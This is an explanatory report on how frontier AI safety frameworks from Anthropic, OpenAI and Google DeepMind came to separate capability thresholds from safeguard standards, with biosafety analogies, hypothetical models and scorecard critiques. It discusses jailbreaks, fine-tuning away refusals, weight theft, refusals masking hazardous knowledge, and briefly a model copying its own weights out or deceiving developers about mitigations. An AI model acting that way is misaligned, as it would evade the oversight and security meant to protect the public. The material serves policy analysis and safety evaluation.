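# How frontier AI safety frameworks separated capability thresholds from safeguard standards, 2023–2025

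## Hazard and containment: two ratings in biosafety and in AI safety frameworks

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable current ("frontier") AI models sets out how it will test them for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. The frameworks deal with severe harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year.

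A company writing a safety framework must decide when a model becomes dangerous and what protections it needs from then on. The first versions partly merged these two questions in a single label or risk score. By 2025 all three companies defined dangerous capabilities separately from the safeguards those capabilities require. Microbiologists have drawn the same distinction for decades, and their version is easier to understand.

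### Microbes and laboratories

Biosafety uses risk groups to rate how much harm a microbe can do and biosafety levels (BSL) to describe the laboratory needed to work with it. The US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (2013), sort microbes into four risk groups by their effect on healthy adults. Group 1 microbes cause no disease, group 2 microbes cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable, and groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease, usually with no treatment available for group 4. Biosafety levels also run from 1 to 4, and each combines working practices, equipment and building design, from an open bench at BSL-1 to sealed suites at BSL-4.

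A pathogen's risk group should not be equated with the biosafety level (BSL) of the same number, as HIV shows. NIH puts HIV in risk group 3, according to the database of the biosafety association ABSA, while Australia and New Zealand put it in group 2. The precautions depend on how easily the virus could reach somebody during the work. The fifth edition of the US manual *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* recommends BSL-2 for blood-contaminated clinical specimens, a BSL-2 facility with BSL-3 practices for growing research quantities of the virus, and full BSL-3 for large volumes or for preparing concentrated virus.

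The World Health Organization's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) states in its foreword that earlier editions, which set out both classifications, led to the misconception that a microbe's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. The fourth edition instead recommends that laboratories assess each job and add heightened or maximum measures to a core set where the risk demands it. It distinguishes a hazard, which is something that could do harm, from a risk, which includes how likely and how severe the harm would be. In the manual's example, a vial of blood containing Ebola virus poses no risk to staff until they come into contact with the blood.

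### The same two questions about an AI model

For an AI model, the counterpart of the risk group is what the model could do, or help someone do, without any added protections. The counterpart of the biosafety level is the set of protections it must have. A capability threshold is a level of ability, which the developer defines in advance, at which a model without added protections could contribute to severe harm. A safeguard standard is a set of protections that must be in place, or a level of protection that the developer must show. The mapping specifies which standard each threshold requires. In biosafety, HIV alone maps to three different sets of precautions, and the mapping for AI may not be any simpler.

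The protections come in two kinds because the wrong person can get at a model in two ways, one of which is to steal it. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, which are stored in computer files. Anyone who copies the files can run the model on other machines, where no company monitors its use. Measures against this are called security safeguards, and how strong they need to be depends on the attacker. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published a scale of five security levels that grades a developer's defences by the attackers they could probably withstand. Level 1 is enough against amateurs, level 2 against professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and company insiders. Level 4 should withstand the routine operations of leading state hacking units, and level 5 should withstand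 the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

The other way is to use the model as any customer does and get it to produce something dangerous. To prevent this, developers use deployment safeguards: they train models to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers), and close the accounts of people who misuse the service. A jailbreak is a prompt, often oddly worded or roundabout, that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of new examples, can teach it a speciality, but it can also remove its refusals. Someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model this way and run it without the company's classifiers, which run on the company's own servers. Deployment safeguards therefore offer very little protection once the weights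 are stolen.

Microbiologists can look up HIV's rating in a table, but AI developers have to find out by experiment what a newly trained model can do, and models easily look weaker than they are. If testers ask a model dangerous questions and only record its refusals, they still don't know what it could do for someone who got past them. Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability before rating it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), whose levels are loosely based on biosafety levels, lists the main techniques: fine-tuning, careful prompting, giving the model tools, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. If weak elicitation leads testers to underrate a model, the safeguards matched to that rating will be too weak.

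### What one number hides

A hypothetical company gives each of its models one danger score from 1 to 4. Its model Rowan can provide some biology information, but nothing that a patient person couldn't find in a library, and scores 2. Without protections, its model Larch could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen, and would score 4. The company adds a classifier to Larch that blocks nearly every such request, tests the result, and gives Larch a 2 as well.

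| | Rowan | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| What it could do without protections | Repeat library knowledge | Coach a beginner through growing a pathogen |
| Added protections | None | Classifier that blocks dangerous requests |
| Single score | 2 | 2 |

A customer who uses both models through the company's website could reasonably treat them alike, but the difference between them matters if hackers copy both sets of weights. Losing Rowan would be a commercial nuisance. The stolen copy of Larch would deserve a 4 because it would no longer have the classifier, yet the single score gave the security team no reason to guard Larch's weights more closely than Rowan's. The score would also mislead if somebody published a jailbreak that worked against the classifier. Larch's score would return to 4, and an outsider following the scores would conclude that the model had become more capable, even though its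 weights had not changed.

A single label for both a model's capability and its protections can also hide a gap between the two. Suppose the company promises "level 3 protection" for "level 3 models". In March, testers find that Larch has reached level 3 in biology, but the protection will not be ready until June. With two ratings, the company can report that Larch has crossed the threshold and that its protection does not yet meet the standard, and everyone knows what the company must do in the meantime. With one label, the company has to decide whether Larch is "at level 3", and it will be somewhat tempted to say no because Larch has only level 2 protection. If the company later weakens the requirements for level 3 protection, the model's label stays the same, and outsiders who know only the label may miss the change.

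A single score is still useful because the public cares most about the danger that remains after precautions. In biosafety, WHO calls this residual risk, as distinct from initial risk, which is the risk of the same work without control measures. A company deciding whether to release Larch needs a judgement of residual risk, but if it keeps only that judgement, it has no means of checking it or of redoing it when a safeguard fails.

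### If-then commitments and METR's 2023 proposal

A mapping from capability thresholds to safeguards binds a company only if the company promises to follow it. The developer usually promises that if a model reaches a given capability, it will have specified protections in place and will hold the model back until it does. People who work on AI policy call these promises if-then commitments. They appeal partly because people can support them without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. Someone who thinks such models are decades away can make the same promise as someone who expects one next spring, because the sceptic expects the promise to require little for a long time.

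The idea reached the companies through ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer specifies the level of AI capability it is prepared to handle with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which continuing to deploy models or scale them up would be too dangerous until those measures improve. ("Scaling" here means any increase in capability, including from better tools and prompting as well as bigger models.) METR credits much of the design to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR posted its account, but Anthropic thanked METR for originating the approach.

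METR's 2023 proposal asked for five components in a developer's policy. The policy should state the developer's limits, meaning the observations about dangerous capabilities that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, and the protections it needs to contain catastrophic risks. It should include an evaluation procedure that catches early warning signs promptly. It should say how the developer will respond if a model passes the limits and the protections cannot be improved quickly enough, including whether the developer is prepared to pause. It should also provide accountability, so that outsiders can verify what the developer does and nobody can change the policy hastily or secretly. The limits are capability thresholds and the protections are safeguard standards. METR listed them separately, so the separation that the companies had reached by 2025 was already in the proposal they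 started from.

In METR's worked example, which concerns biological weapons, a language model could lead a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail. The developer would then need to ensure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get such help from the model, and that its information security was strong enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the weights or otherwise getting around the restrictions. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it must not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it must secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. This difference makes sense because withholding a model from users keeps them from misusing it, but the weights can be stolen as soon as they exist. A developer that meets both conditions may keep deploying the model,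 which matters because the same capabilities are likely to be useful in medical research.

Another of METR's examples, autonomous replication and adaptation, needs different protections. This is an ability some models might develop to acquire resources, copy themselves to new machines and adapt to obstacles. Refusing bad requests does little about that. The main safeguard METR proposes is very strong information security, since the model itself might copy its weights out of the developer's systems. In the longer run, assurance that the model's aims are sound might supplement or replace that security. If a model gains the ability before the security is in place, the developer might confine the model to extremely secure settings or pause development. For capabilities that could bring about human extinction, METR thought that adequate protections might need advances in basic science, and that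 a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. METR offered all of these pairings as best guesses, but they show that a sensible mapping can match different dangers with different kinds of protection, rather than requiring more of the same protection as danger increases.

METR acknowledged that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that nobody could promise tests that would catch real warning signs without constant false alarms. It also did not expect voluntary commitments to contain the risks by themselves. In October 2023, after some readers worried that people would treat such policies as a substitute for regulation, METR edited the text to say that they were not.

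The hardest problem was competition. If careful developers pause and careless ones do not, the policies could make matters worse. METR therefore proposed an escape clause. A developer may in some scenarios continue scaling if it believes the risks from other companies' scaling are unacceptably high and it has exhausted other remedies. It must then tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. This is a large exception, and it would apply just when commercial pressure is strongest. Still, the clause does not change the threshold. The developer drops the response it had committed to, but admits that the condition requiring it has been met. That admission would be much harder to get from a company that had only one rating and could lower it by calling its protections adequate.

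At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that had appeared by March 2025. Eleven describe measures to secure model weights and eleven describe deployment safeguards, but only nine contain capability thresholds. The policies of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not, and a promise to protect against risks is hard to break if it doesn't define when the protections become necessary. Seven policies set conditions for halting development, and seven state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in testing. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all nine of the elements that METR looked for, but they defined their thresholds quite differently and used different rules to link safeguards to them.

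## Anthropic's 2023 policy: one label for models and for safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy turned METR's if-then promise into numbered tiers called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Version 1.0, from September 2023, covers only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Each level has its own deployment measures and "containment measures". The containment measures are mostly security safeguards, but they also include a duty to test for signs of the next level.

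A table near the front sets out the whole scheme. In condensed form it runs:

| Level | Dangerous capabilities | Containment measures (to store the weights) | Deployment measures (for any use, internal or external) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a 2018 language model or a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs only, such as bioweapons information that no search engine would turn up but that is too unreliable to use | Tests for ASL-3 warning signs; security against opportunistic attackers | Current good practice, such as a usage policy, training to refuse harmful requests and a way to report faults |
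| ASL-3 | Low-level autonomous capabilities, or a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse | Tests for ASL-4 warning signs; security that will probably stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states; need-to-know access to training techniques | Automated detection of misuse, controls on internal use, time limits for fixing jailbreaks, and expert attempts to break the safeguards |
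| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

The measures accumulate, so ASL-3 includes everything listed for ASL-2. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its best model at the time, as ASL-2 and thought other companies' leading models probably belonged there too. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to be hard to meet and to start to matter within a year or two.

The most demanding of them concerns red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. World-class experts must spend at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic and fail to get help from the model that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic thus committed to a test result, which is a stronger promise than committing only to run the tests, since a company could run them and still release a model that did badly. If customers can fine-tune the model, the testers must be allowed to as well,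 and Anthropic admitted that a model whose weights it released might never pass.

### What "ASL-3" referred to

On the policy's second page, Anthropic describes the levels as "a series of AI capability thresholds", each with its own stricter precautions. In footnote 4, three pages later, it explains that ASL-N primarily means a specific set of safety measures, as a biosafety level does, but that it is "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-N if its capabilities merit those measures. On the next page, Anthropic adopts this colloquial use in its formal definition of an ASL-3 model, which is based entirely on what the model can do. In a note beneath the definition, it says that ASL-3 is meant to characterise "the model's underlying knowledge and abilities". In its announcement of the policy, published the same day, Anthropic also applies the levels to AI systems, then refers to "ASL-3 measures"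 a few lines later.

The confusion was mostly about terminology. The table already had one column for capabilities and two for protections. The definition of an ASL-3 model ignored safeguards, and nothing in version 1.0 allowed good safeguards to lower a model's level. The definition covered anything the model could do immediately or after extra work costing less than 1% of what its training cost. Anthropic chose that allowance with theft in mind, since a thief could almost certainly fine-tune away a model's refusals for less. Larch, the hypothetical model that could coach a beginner through growing a pathogen, would therefore have been an ASL-3 model with or without its classifier. Red-teaming before release, by contrast, tested the model with its protections switched on, and Anthropic pointed out this difference in the policy.

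The policy merged the two questions when it mapped capabilities to protections. Because both shared a number, Anthropic never had to state separately which protections a given capability needed, or why. Footnote 4 also defines an ASL-3 model as one that needs ASL-3 measures, so a model's level would change if Anthropic changed its mind about which measures its capabilities needed. Someone who heard that Anthropic had "reached ASL-3" could not tell whether it had built a more dangerous model or finished a security project. *Vaniver’s thoughts on Anthropic’s RSP* avoids this ambiguity by referring to "ASL-3 labs" and "ASL-3 models", which is clearer than the policy's own wording.

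### Two triggers and one package

A model could reach ASL-3 by either of two routes. One was misuse, which applied if access to the model would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with having only search engines and textbooks. Anthropic gave no figure for "substantially". For each field, starting with biology, it planned to work out who might attempt what kind of attack, then which capabilities would help them, then which tests would reveal those capabilities.

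The other route was autonomous replication, for which Anthropic did give figures. An appendix lists five sample tasks, each of which should take a human expert between two and eight hours. They range from adding an administration page to Flask, a common tool for building websites, to writing a worm that uses a language model to spread across poorly secured machines. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten tries, with a budget of about $1,000 per try, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks. The main text calls this a "50% aggregate success rate", but a model could reach the threshold with three successes in fifty attempts, one on each of three tasks. Anthropic chose a low threshold because it expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten, and because it wanted the test to give early warning.

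Either route triggered the whole ASL-3 package. If a model was good with computers but knew no biology, passing three of the tasks still required Anthropic to have experts probe it for help with biological weapons, watch its users for attempts at catastrophic misuse, keep records of their requests for at least 30 days, and protect its weights from criminal gangs. Yet Anthropic judged a model at this level unlikely to survive in the real world or to get past even simple measures against stealing its own weights. The security was mainly meant to stop thieves from using the model as a weapon, and secondarily to stop anyone from improving a stolen copy until it could spread. Much of the package therefore served little purpose for a model that reached ASL-3 through autonomy alone. The changelog in the April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that since 2024 the company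 has not considered autonomy at this level enough to require the ASL-3 standard.

Critics noticed this bundling early. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, an online dialogue from late 2023, one participant wondered whether grouping the danger of AI systems taking control with misuse, which seemed less alarming, was a mistake or was useful because some countermeasures work against both. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, compared the policy with British government guidance and found even "misuse" too broad a category. They argued that a significant increase in cyber risk might look nothing like a significant increase in biological risk and would almost certainly call for different precautions. They acknowledged that Anthropic was already testing the two separately in practice, as its report on the Claude 3 models showed.

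They also objected that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed the misuse threshold, so no outsider could verify it. They were right about that, but a numerical threshold doesn't solve the problem by itself. An outsider could have checked whether a model met the autonomy threshold by passing three tasks out of five, but the result would have established very little about whether the model needed ASL-3 protection. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) argues that deciding in advance which test results count as crossing a threshold helps keep commercial pressure from loosening the standard, but concedes that the resulting thresholds may be somewhat crude or arbitrary.

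### Footnote 5 and the moving baseline

A model's level could also fall without any change to the model, because the levels measure risk relative to a baseline (footnote 5). A model that at first merits ASL-3 measures might later drop to ASL-2 if biological or cyber defences improve, or if dangerous information becomes easier to find elsewhere.

If a cheap new vaccine made Larch's pathogen nearly harmless, Larch might then count as an ASL-2 model, even though it could coach a beginner exactly as well as before. The new label would be sensible as a rule about safeguards, since there would be less to guard against, but false as a description of Larch's knowledge and abilities.

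Anthropic did exclude other companies' language models from the baseline, to avoid what footnote 5 terms a "race to the bottom", in which each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Vaniver thought the remaining baseline was still too easy to get around and suggested freezing it, for example at what search engines offered in 2021. The drawback is that a model with a baseline from 2019 might not be able to discuss the coronavirus. The main text measures misuse against "today's baseline", which fits a frozen baseline better than it fits footnote 5. A commenter on Vaniver's post accepted that better defences should lower a model's level but objected to the clause about information, because a developer whose model leaked a dangerous fact would benefit if that fact appeared elsewhere. The commenter added that availability may also be the wrong thing to measure, because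 a search engine might report a suspicious search to the police while a chatbot's developer might not.

The baseline caused a different problem at ASL-4. In one version of Anthropic's early guess at the ASL-4 definition, AI had become the primary source of risk in a field such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues read this as a comparison with the risk from everything except AI. On that reading, if biotechnology pushed the non-AI risk up to 10% a year, a model would not reach ASL-4 until the risk from AI was also 10%. If the non-AI risk fell far enough, a model could reach ASL-4 even though the risk from AI had not grown. So better defences might lower a model's level under footnote 5 but raise it under the early ASL-4 definition.

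Anderson-Samways and colleagues proposed an absolute limit instead, based on those used in industries where accidents can kill many people at once. For events with at least 1,000 deaths, the maximum tolerances they found ranged from one in ten thousand to one in ten billion per year. They tentatively suggested putting ASL-4 somewhere in that range and ASL-3 a hundred times lower, with the risk calculated before any safeguards. This would stop the threshold from moving with the baseline, but it would require estimating very small probabilities for events that have never happened. They also recommended keeping qualitative thresholds alongside the numbers.

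### The promise to pause

In bold type on the policy's second page, Anthropic commits to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outruns its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The rest of the policy mostly removes the discretion that "and/or" seems to allow. Training stops if the containment measures are missing, but if only the deployment measures are missing, Anthropic may hold the model without deploying it. Anthropic also commits to managing its finances so that it can afford a pause. It reserves the right to loosen the restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent.

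To pause in time, Anthropic had to detect dangerous capabilities before they fully developed. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, and every three months regardless. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. For example, if the danger began at 6 units, the tests would trigger from 1 unit upwards. A model tested at 0.9 units would not trigger them, but the next test, at 3.6 units, would do so before the model reached 6.

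If the next level's containment measures are ready when a model triggers a test, Anthropic activates them and continues training. If they aren't, it stops training and investigates. If it finds that the test was too cautious, it must write a better test and amend the policy before resuming. If the model is close to the next level, training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place. If the model has already reached the next level, Anthropic locks down the weights and its senior managers consider whether to delete them.

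Vaniver objected that nobody knows a new model's level until somebody tests it, and in the meantime the model is held at a company with ASL-2 security. By the time tests show that it belongs at ASL-3, it may be too late to secure it properly, and the pause could alert thieves that there is something worth stealing. A commenter replied that the buffer addresses this, because the tests trigger before the model is dangerous. The counterargument was that some model will still be the first to cross the line, and it would be safer if the company already had ASL-3 security when that happened. Version 1.0 called for forecasts before each training run but attached no obligation to them, so it did not settle whether researchers should go ahead if they saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold step would cross the line. The buffer also depended on knowing how far away the danger was, and Anthropic dropped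 the sixfold figure in 2024 because the science of testing could not support it.

How much the pause constrained developers depended largely on ASL-4. The ASL-3 security measures were expensive, but companies broadly knew how to carry them out, and a developer that finished them early would never have to pause. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4, and until it did, ASL-3 had no upper limit. A participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called the policy an IOU on the most important questions, and put the chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some specific precautions within two years at about 60%, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first. The other participant worried about the remaining 40%, in which the policy would have won Anthropic the support of people concerned about AI safety but the missing tests and precautions would never have appeared. *Responsible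 Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* objects to the word "responsible" altogether, arguing that nobody could rule out a 1% risk of human extinction at ASL-3.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay from February 2026, an Anthropic employee who had worked with METR on the original idea writes that a substantial voluntary pause was not a core goal. The hope was that a company that had publicly tied a capability to a set of protections would be embarrassed to reach the capability without the protections, and would hurry to build them. The policy's sentence in bold type reads like a binding promise to stop unilaterally, and the employee concedes that people easily took the policy for one and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

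By May 2024 Anthropic had accepted that the original policy was ambiguous in places, and it restated its commitments. It used "Red Line Capabilities" for abilities that would be too dangerous under current protections, and "ASL-2 Standard" and "ASL-3 Standard" for the protections themselves. It restated its promise to pause as a promise to train, store and deploy models with Red Line Capabilities only when it could apply the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic wrote the distinction between capabilities and protections into the policy in October 2024.

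## OpenAI's 2023 framework: one risk scale, scored before and after mitigation

OpenAI published its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's. OpenAI's framework scores each model twice on the same scale, once without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and once with them (post-mitigation), and uses the two scores for different decisions. The hypothetical model Larch would score high before the company added its classifier and lower afterwards, and the security team would know from the first score to guard its weights. The framework's weakness was how OpenAI planned to determine the post-mitigation score.

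### Four categories, four levels

OpenAI tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (CBRN). A model could score low, medium, high or critical in each, and its worst score became its overall score. In CBRN, a low-scoring model was about as useful as textbooks and search engines. At medium, it gave experts meaningful help with making a known threat. At high, it gave such help to people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat. At critical, it could help anyone make a known threat, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself once connected to laboratory equipment.

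OpenAI's definitions of its "risk levels" mostly describe what a model can do, so the levels work well as capability thresholds but are harder to apply to a model with safeguards. Read literally, a high post-mitigation score in CBRN means that the safeguarded model can still help a biology student create a CBRN threat. OpenAI planned to test for this by running "the same evaluations" on the model with and without safeguards.

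For the pre-mitigation score, testers would use carefully written prompts and versions of the model fine-tuned for the particular misuse, with no safeguards in place. They would repeat the tests at least whenever effective compute had more than doubled, whereas Anthropic allowed a fourfold increase between tests. For the post-mitigation score, they would test the model again with its safeguards on.

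### Three rules and the scores they used

| Decision | Score that governs it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying the model | Post-mitigation | Medium or below |
| Developing it further | Post-mitigation | High or below |
| Protecting its weights | Pre-mitigation | Hardened security from high upwards |

The rules also applied if a model was forecast to reach the relevant level, because better security takes time to build. At the critical level, OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

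The security required depends on the pre-mitigation score because, as OpenAI recognised, people could get round its safeguards by stealing the model. In one of its worked examples, a newly trained model scores high in persuasion. OpenAI must then bring the post-mitigation score down to medium before release. Because the pre-mitigation score stays high, OpenAI must also secure the weights against anyone who would want them, probably including foreign disinformation groups.

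In WHO's terms, the first score measures initial risk and the second residual risk. OpenAI separated the hazard from the risk that remained after precautions more explicitly than Anthropic had. It was much vaguer about the precautions themselves. For instance, hardened security "might require" restricting access to a short list of named people, and OpenAI's own security team would judge what was enough. For deployment, any safeguard was acceptable if it lowered the score to medium.

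### Why a model that refuses gets a low score

Suppose testers ask a model 100 questions about growing dangerous pathogens and give it a point for each correct answer. A refusal earns no point, just like a wrong answer. If the company then trains the model to refuse such questions and repeats the test, the score will drop close to zero, even if the training has removed none of the knowledge. Anyone who finds a jailbreak can still get the answers.

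The same low score therefore means different things before and after mitigation. Before mitigation, the model attempts the questions, so a low score is good evidence that it can't answer them, provided the elicitation was thorough. After mitigation, a low score may show only that the model refuses these questions when asked in this way. The test did not measure how hard it would be to stop the model from refusing.

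Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Suppose Larch gets 70% of its answers right when it tries, and the company has set medium at 20% and high at 50%. Larch's score is the share of questions it answers times the share of those answers that are right. Without safeguards, it answers everything and scores 70%, which is high. The company then builds three safer versions. Two have refusal training and each answers only 10% of the questions, so they score 10% × 70% = 7%. The company retrains the third from scratch without the dangerous literature, and it answers every question but gets only 7% right.

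| | Fragile refusals | Sturdy refusals | Dangerous data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same test, safeguards on | 7% (low) | 7% (low) | 7% (low) |
| With the best jailbreak anyone finds | 80% × 70% = 56% (high) | 20% × 70% = 14% (low) | 7% (low) |
| Stolen, with refusals trained away | 70% (high) | 70% (high) | 7% (low) |

The table assumes that a jailbreak doesn't make the answers worse and that the thief has no dangerous literature to train on. The company could release any of the three under the deployment rule, because all of them score 7% after mitigation, but the first would return to high once its jailbreak spread. The company could have learned from the pre-mitigation score that it should guard the weights of the first two, but not which of them was safe to release.

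OpenAI anticipated part of this problem. It promised to look for the "worst known case" in safeguarded models too, and its scorecard template calls for the best known elicitation techniques both before and after mitigation. If testers try jailbreaks, the post-mitigation score becomes evidence of robustness, but what it measures depends on how hard they try. If they simply ask the questions, they measure refusal. If they fine-tune the model, as someone who had stolen it would, they can remove the refusals and get the pre-mitigation score back, so no amount of refusal training could pass. A useful test falls between these extremes. It uses the attacks a customer could mount against the whole system, including its filters, with a stated amount of effort. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures included a similar test, which required experts to spend dozens of hours trying to get dangerous help and fail.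 OpenAI didn't specify what kind of attacker testers should simulate or how much effort they should make.

The method could also give a safeguard too little credit. OpenAI's examples of mitigations include restricting a model to trusted users and alerting its distributors, and OpenAI noted that the first might be enough to make a high-scoring model releasable. That may well be true, but the restriction would not change the model's answers to the 100 questions. To credit it, someone would have to set the test result aside and make a judgement, and the framework did not explain how.

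### Early reactions

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out an example of this in OpenAI's sample scorecard. The scorecard shows a model's persuasion score falling from medium to low because mitigations reduce the quality of its writing from that of a newspaper opinion piece to that of a poor article. Mowshowitz objected that if the mitigation made the model refuse political requests, the important risk remained, since people can be dangerously persuaded of many other things. He suggested also testing harmless persuasion, which a model has no reason to refuse. A model that can persuade people to drink more water can probably persuade them to buy Coca-Cola. Such tests measure an ability that refusals would otherwise hide, though they work less well in biology, where harmless questions may not require the dangerous knowledge.

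Mowshowitz approved of scoring every model before mitigation, because somebody might steal the model, it might do something dangerous during training, or it might deceive its developers about whether the mitigations had worked. He thought the pre-mitigation score also gave some idea of the threat from competitors' models, especially open-weight ones. The post-mitigation score worried him more. Each level covers a wide range, so a company could move a model from just above the high threshold to just below it and call it medium. Worse, it could keep adjusting the model against the tests until it technically passed.

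The strongest objection was to the rule that a model scoring critical before mitigation could stay in development if safeguards brought it down to high. Mowshowitz argued that at this level mitigations should not count unless they were continuous, because nobody knew that the training process itself was safe. He thought the model should have to come back down to high without mitigations, or the company should have to isolate it and stop enhancing it. The objection is sound for some of the dangers OpenAI listed. For example, one definition of critical autonomy is that a model can copy its own weights out past the company's current security, and refusing customers' requests would not prevent that. OpenAI did promise to continue development only if it could reasonably assure itself that doing so was safe. Mowshowitz thought this promise could cover a lot if the company honoured its spirit, but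 that such an important decision needed firmer rules.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, at first welcomed the framework in a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, because it set out in advance how security, deployment and development would depend on test results. A day later Stein-Perlman withdrew most of the praise, writing that the structure still seemed good but the thresholds for high and critical looked so demanding that a system might plausibly kill everyone without reaching critical in any category. Mowshowitz also thought the thresholds were too high. OpenAI's rules required no mitigation for a model just short of high, so setting that threshold too high would have made the rest of the design ineffective, however well OpenAI measured its safeguards.

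Stein-Perlman also noticed that the security details were "basically unspecified" and that "deployment" seemed to mean only release outside the company. Under Anthropic's policy, internal use also counted as deployment. OpenAI could apparently give any of its staff access to a model that scored high even after mitigation, subject only to the security rule.

### The scorecards

In 2024 the deployment rule did not hold back either of OpenAI's main new models, because neither scored above medium. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises its leadership, gave GPT-4o pre-mitigation ratings in August of borderline medium in persuasion and low in the other three categories. The model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in three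 of twelve comparisons. The persuasion rating made GPT-4o medium risk overall. OpenAI gave no separate ratings after mitigation and did not need them, since it could already release a medium-risk model.

The o1 models followed in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reproduces the scorecard, which again gives one rating per category. CBRN and persuasion were rated medium, and cybersecurity and autonomy low. OpenAI rated CBRN medium because the models could help experts. If it had found that o1-preview, the first of these models, could also coach novices through laboratory work, it would have had to rate the model high and delay its release until safeguards lowered the rating. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique by an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, points out that most of the published results came from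 a nearly finished model with its mitigations already on. That is the wrong version for deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold, because refusals can only lower its score. They may not have lowered it much here, since the final model got 81% on one test about mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with about 79% for human experts using Google.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published in early 2025 under the same framework, reports pre- and post-mitigation results on long-form questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat. The pre-mitigation model scored 25%, 28%, 59%, 0% and 19%. The post-mitigation model scored 0% on all five, "due to refusals". The mitigations had clearly not removed the model's knowledge of biology, because on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge the pre-mitigation model scored 83% and the post-mitigation model 85%.

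OpenAI also tested GPT-4.5 on two sets of adversarial prompts that testers had developed against other models. The model avoided unsafe answers on only 51% of the first set and 46% of the second. These prompts were deliberately difficult and covered subjects such as illicit advice and planning attacks rather than the biology questions, so the results can't be used to estimate how often a jailbreak would have worked on those questions. They are still a good reason not to read the row of zeros as a measure of safety.

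Despite the zeros, the Safety Advisory Group rated GPT-4.5 medium for CBRN after mitigation. A month earlier, according to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the group had given o3-mini the same ratings before and after mitigation in every category, "to err on the side of caution", although the safeguarded version reliably refused the long-form biology questions. This was sensible, but it left the post-mitigation score with little purpose. If the group gave refusals no credit, they could not bring a high-scoring model back to medium. Giving them full credit would let almost any model pass.

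In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* rated its web-browsing research agent medium risk in all four categories. It also warned that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, which would raise their rating to high. Two months later, OpenAI replaced the scorecard with separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, as its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains.

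## Google DeepMind's framework, 2024–2025: separate scales for capability, security and deployment

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, became the third company to publish a safety framework when it released its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The framework used one scale for what a model can do, another for the security of its weights, and a third for the safeguards on its use, whereas OpenAI had scored each model twice on a single scale. This separated capability from protection more than either earlier framework had, but version 1.0 had no rule to connect them. The company added one in 2025 and dropped its deployment scale at the same time.

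### Working back from the harm

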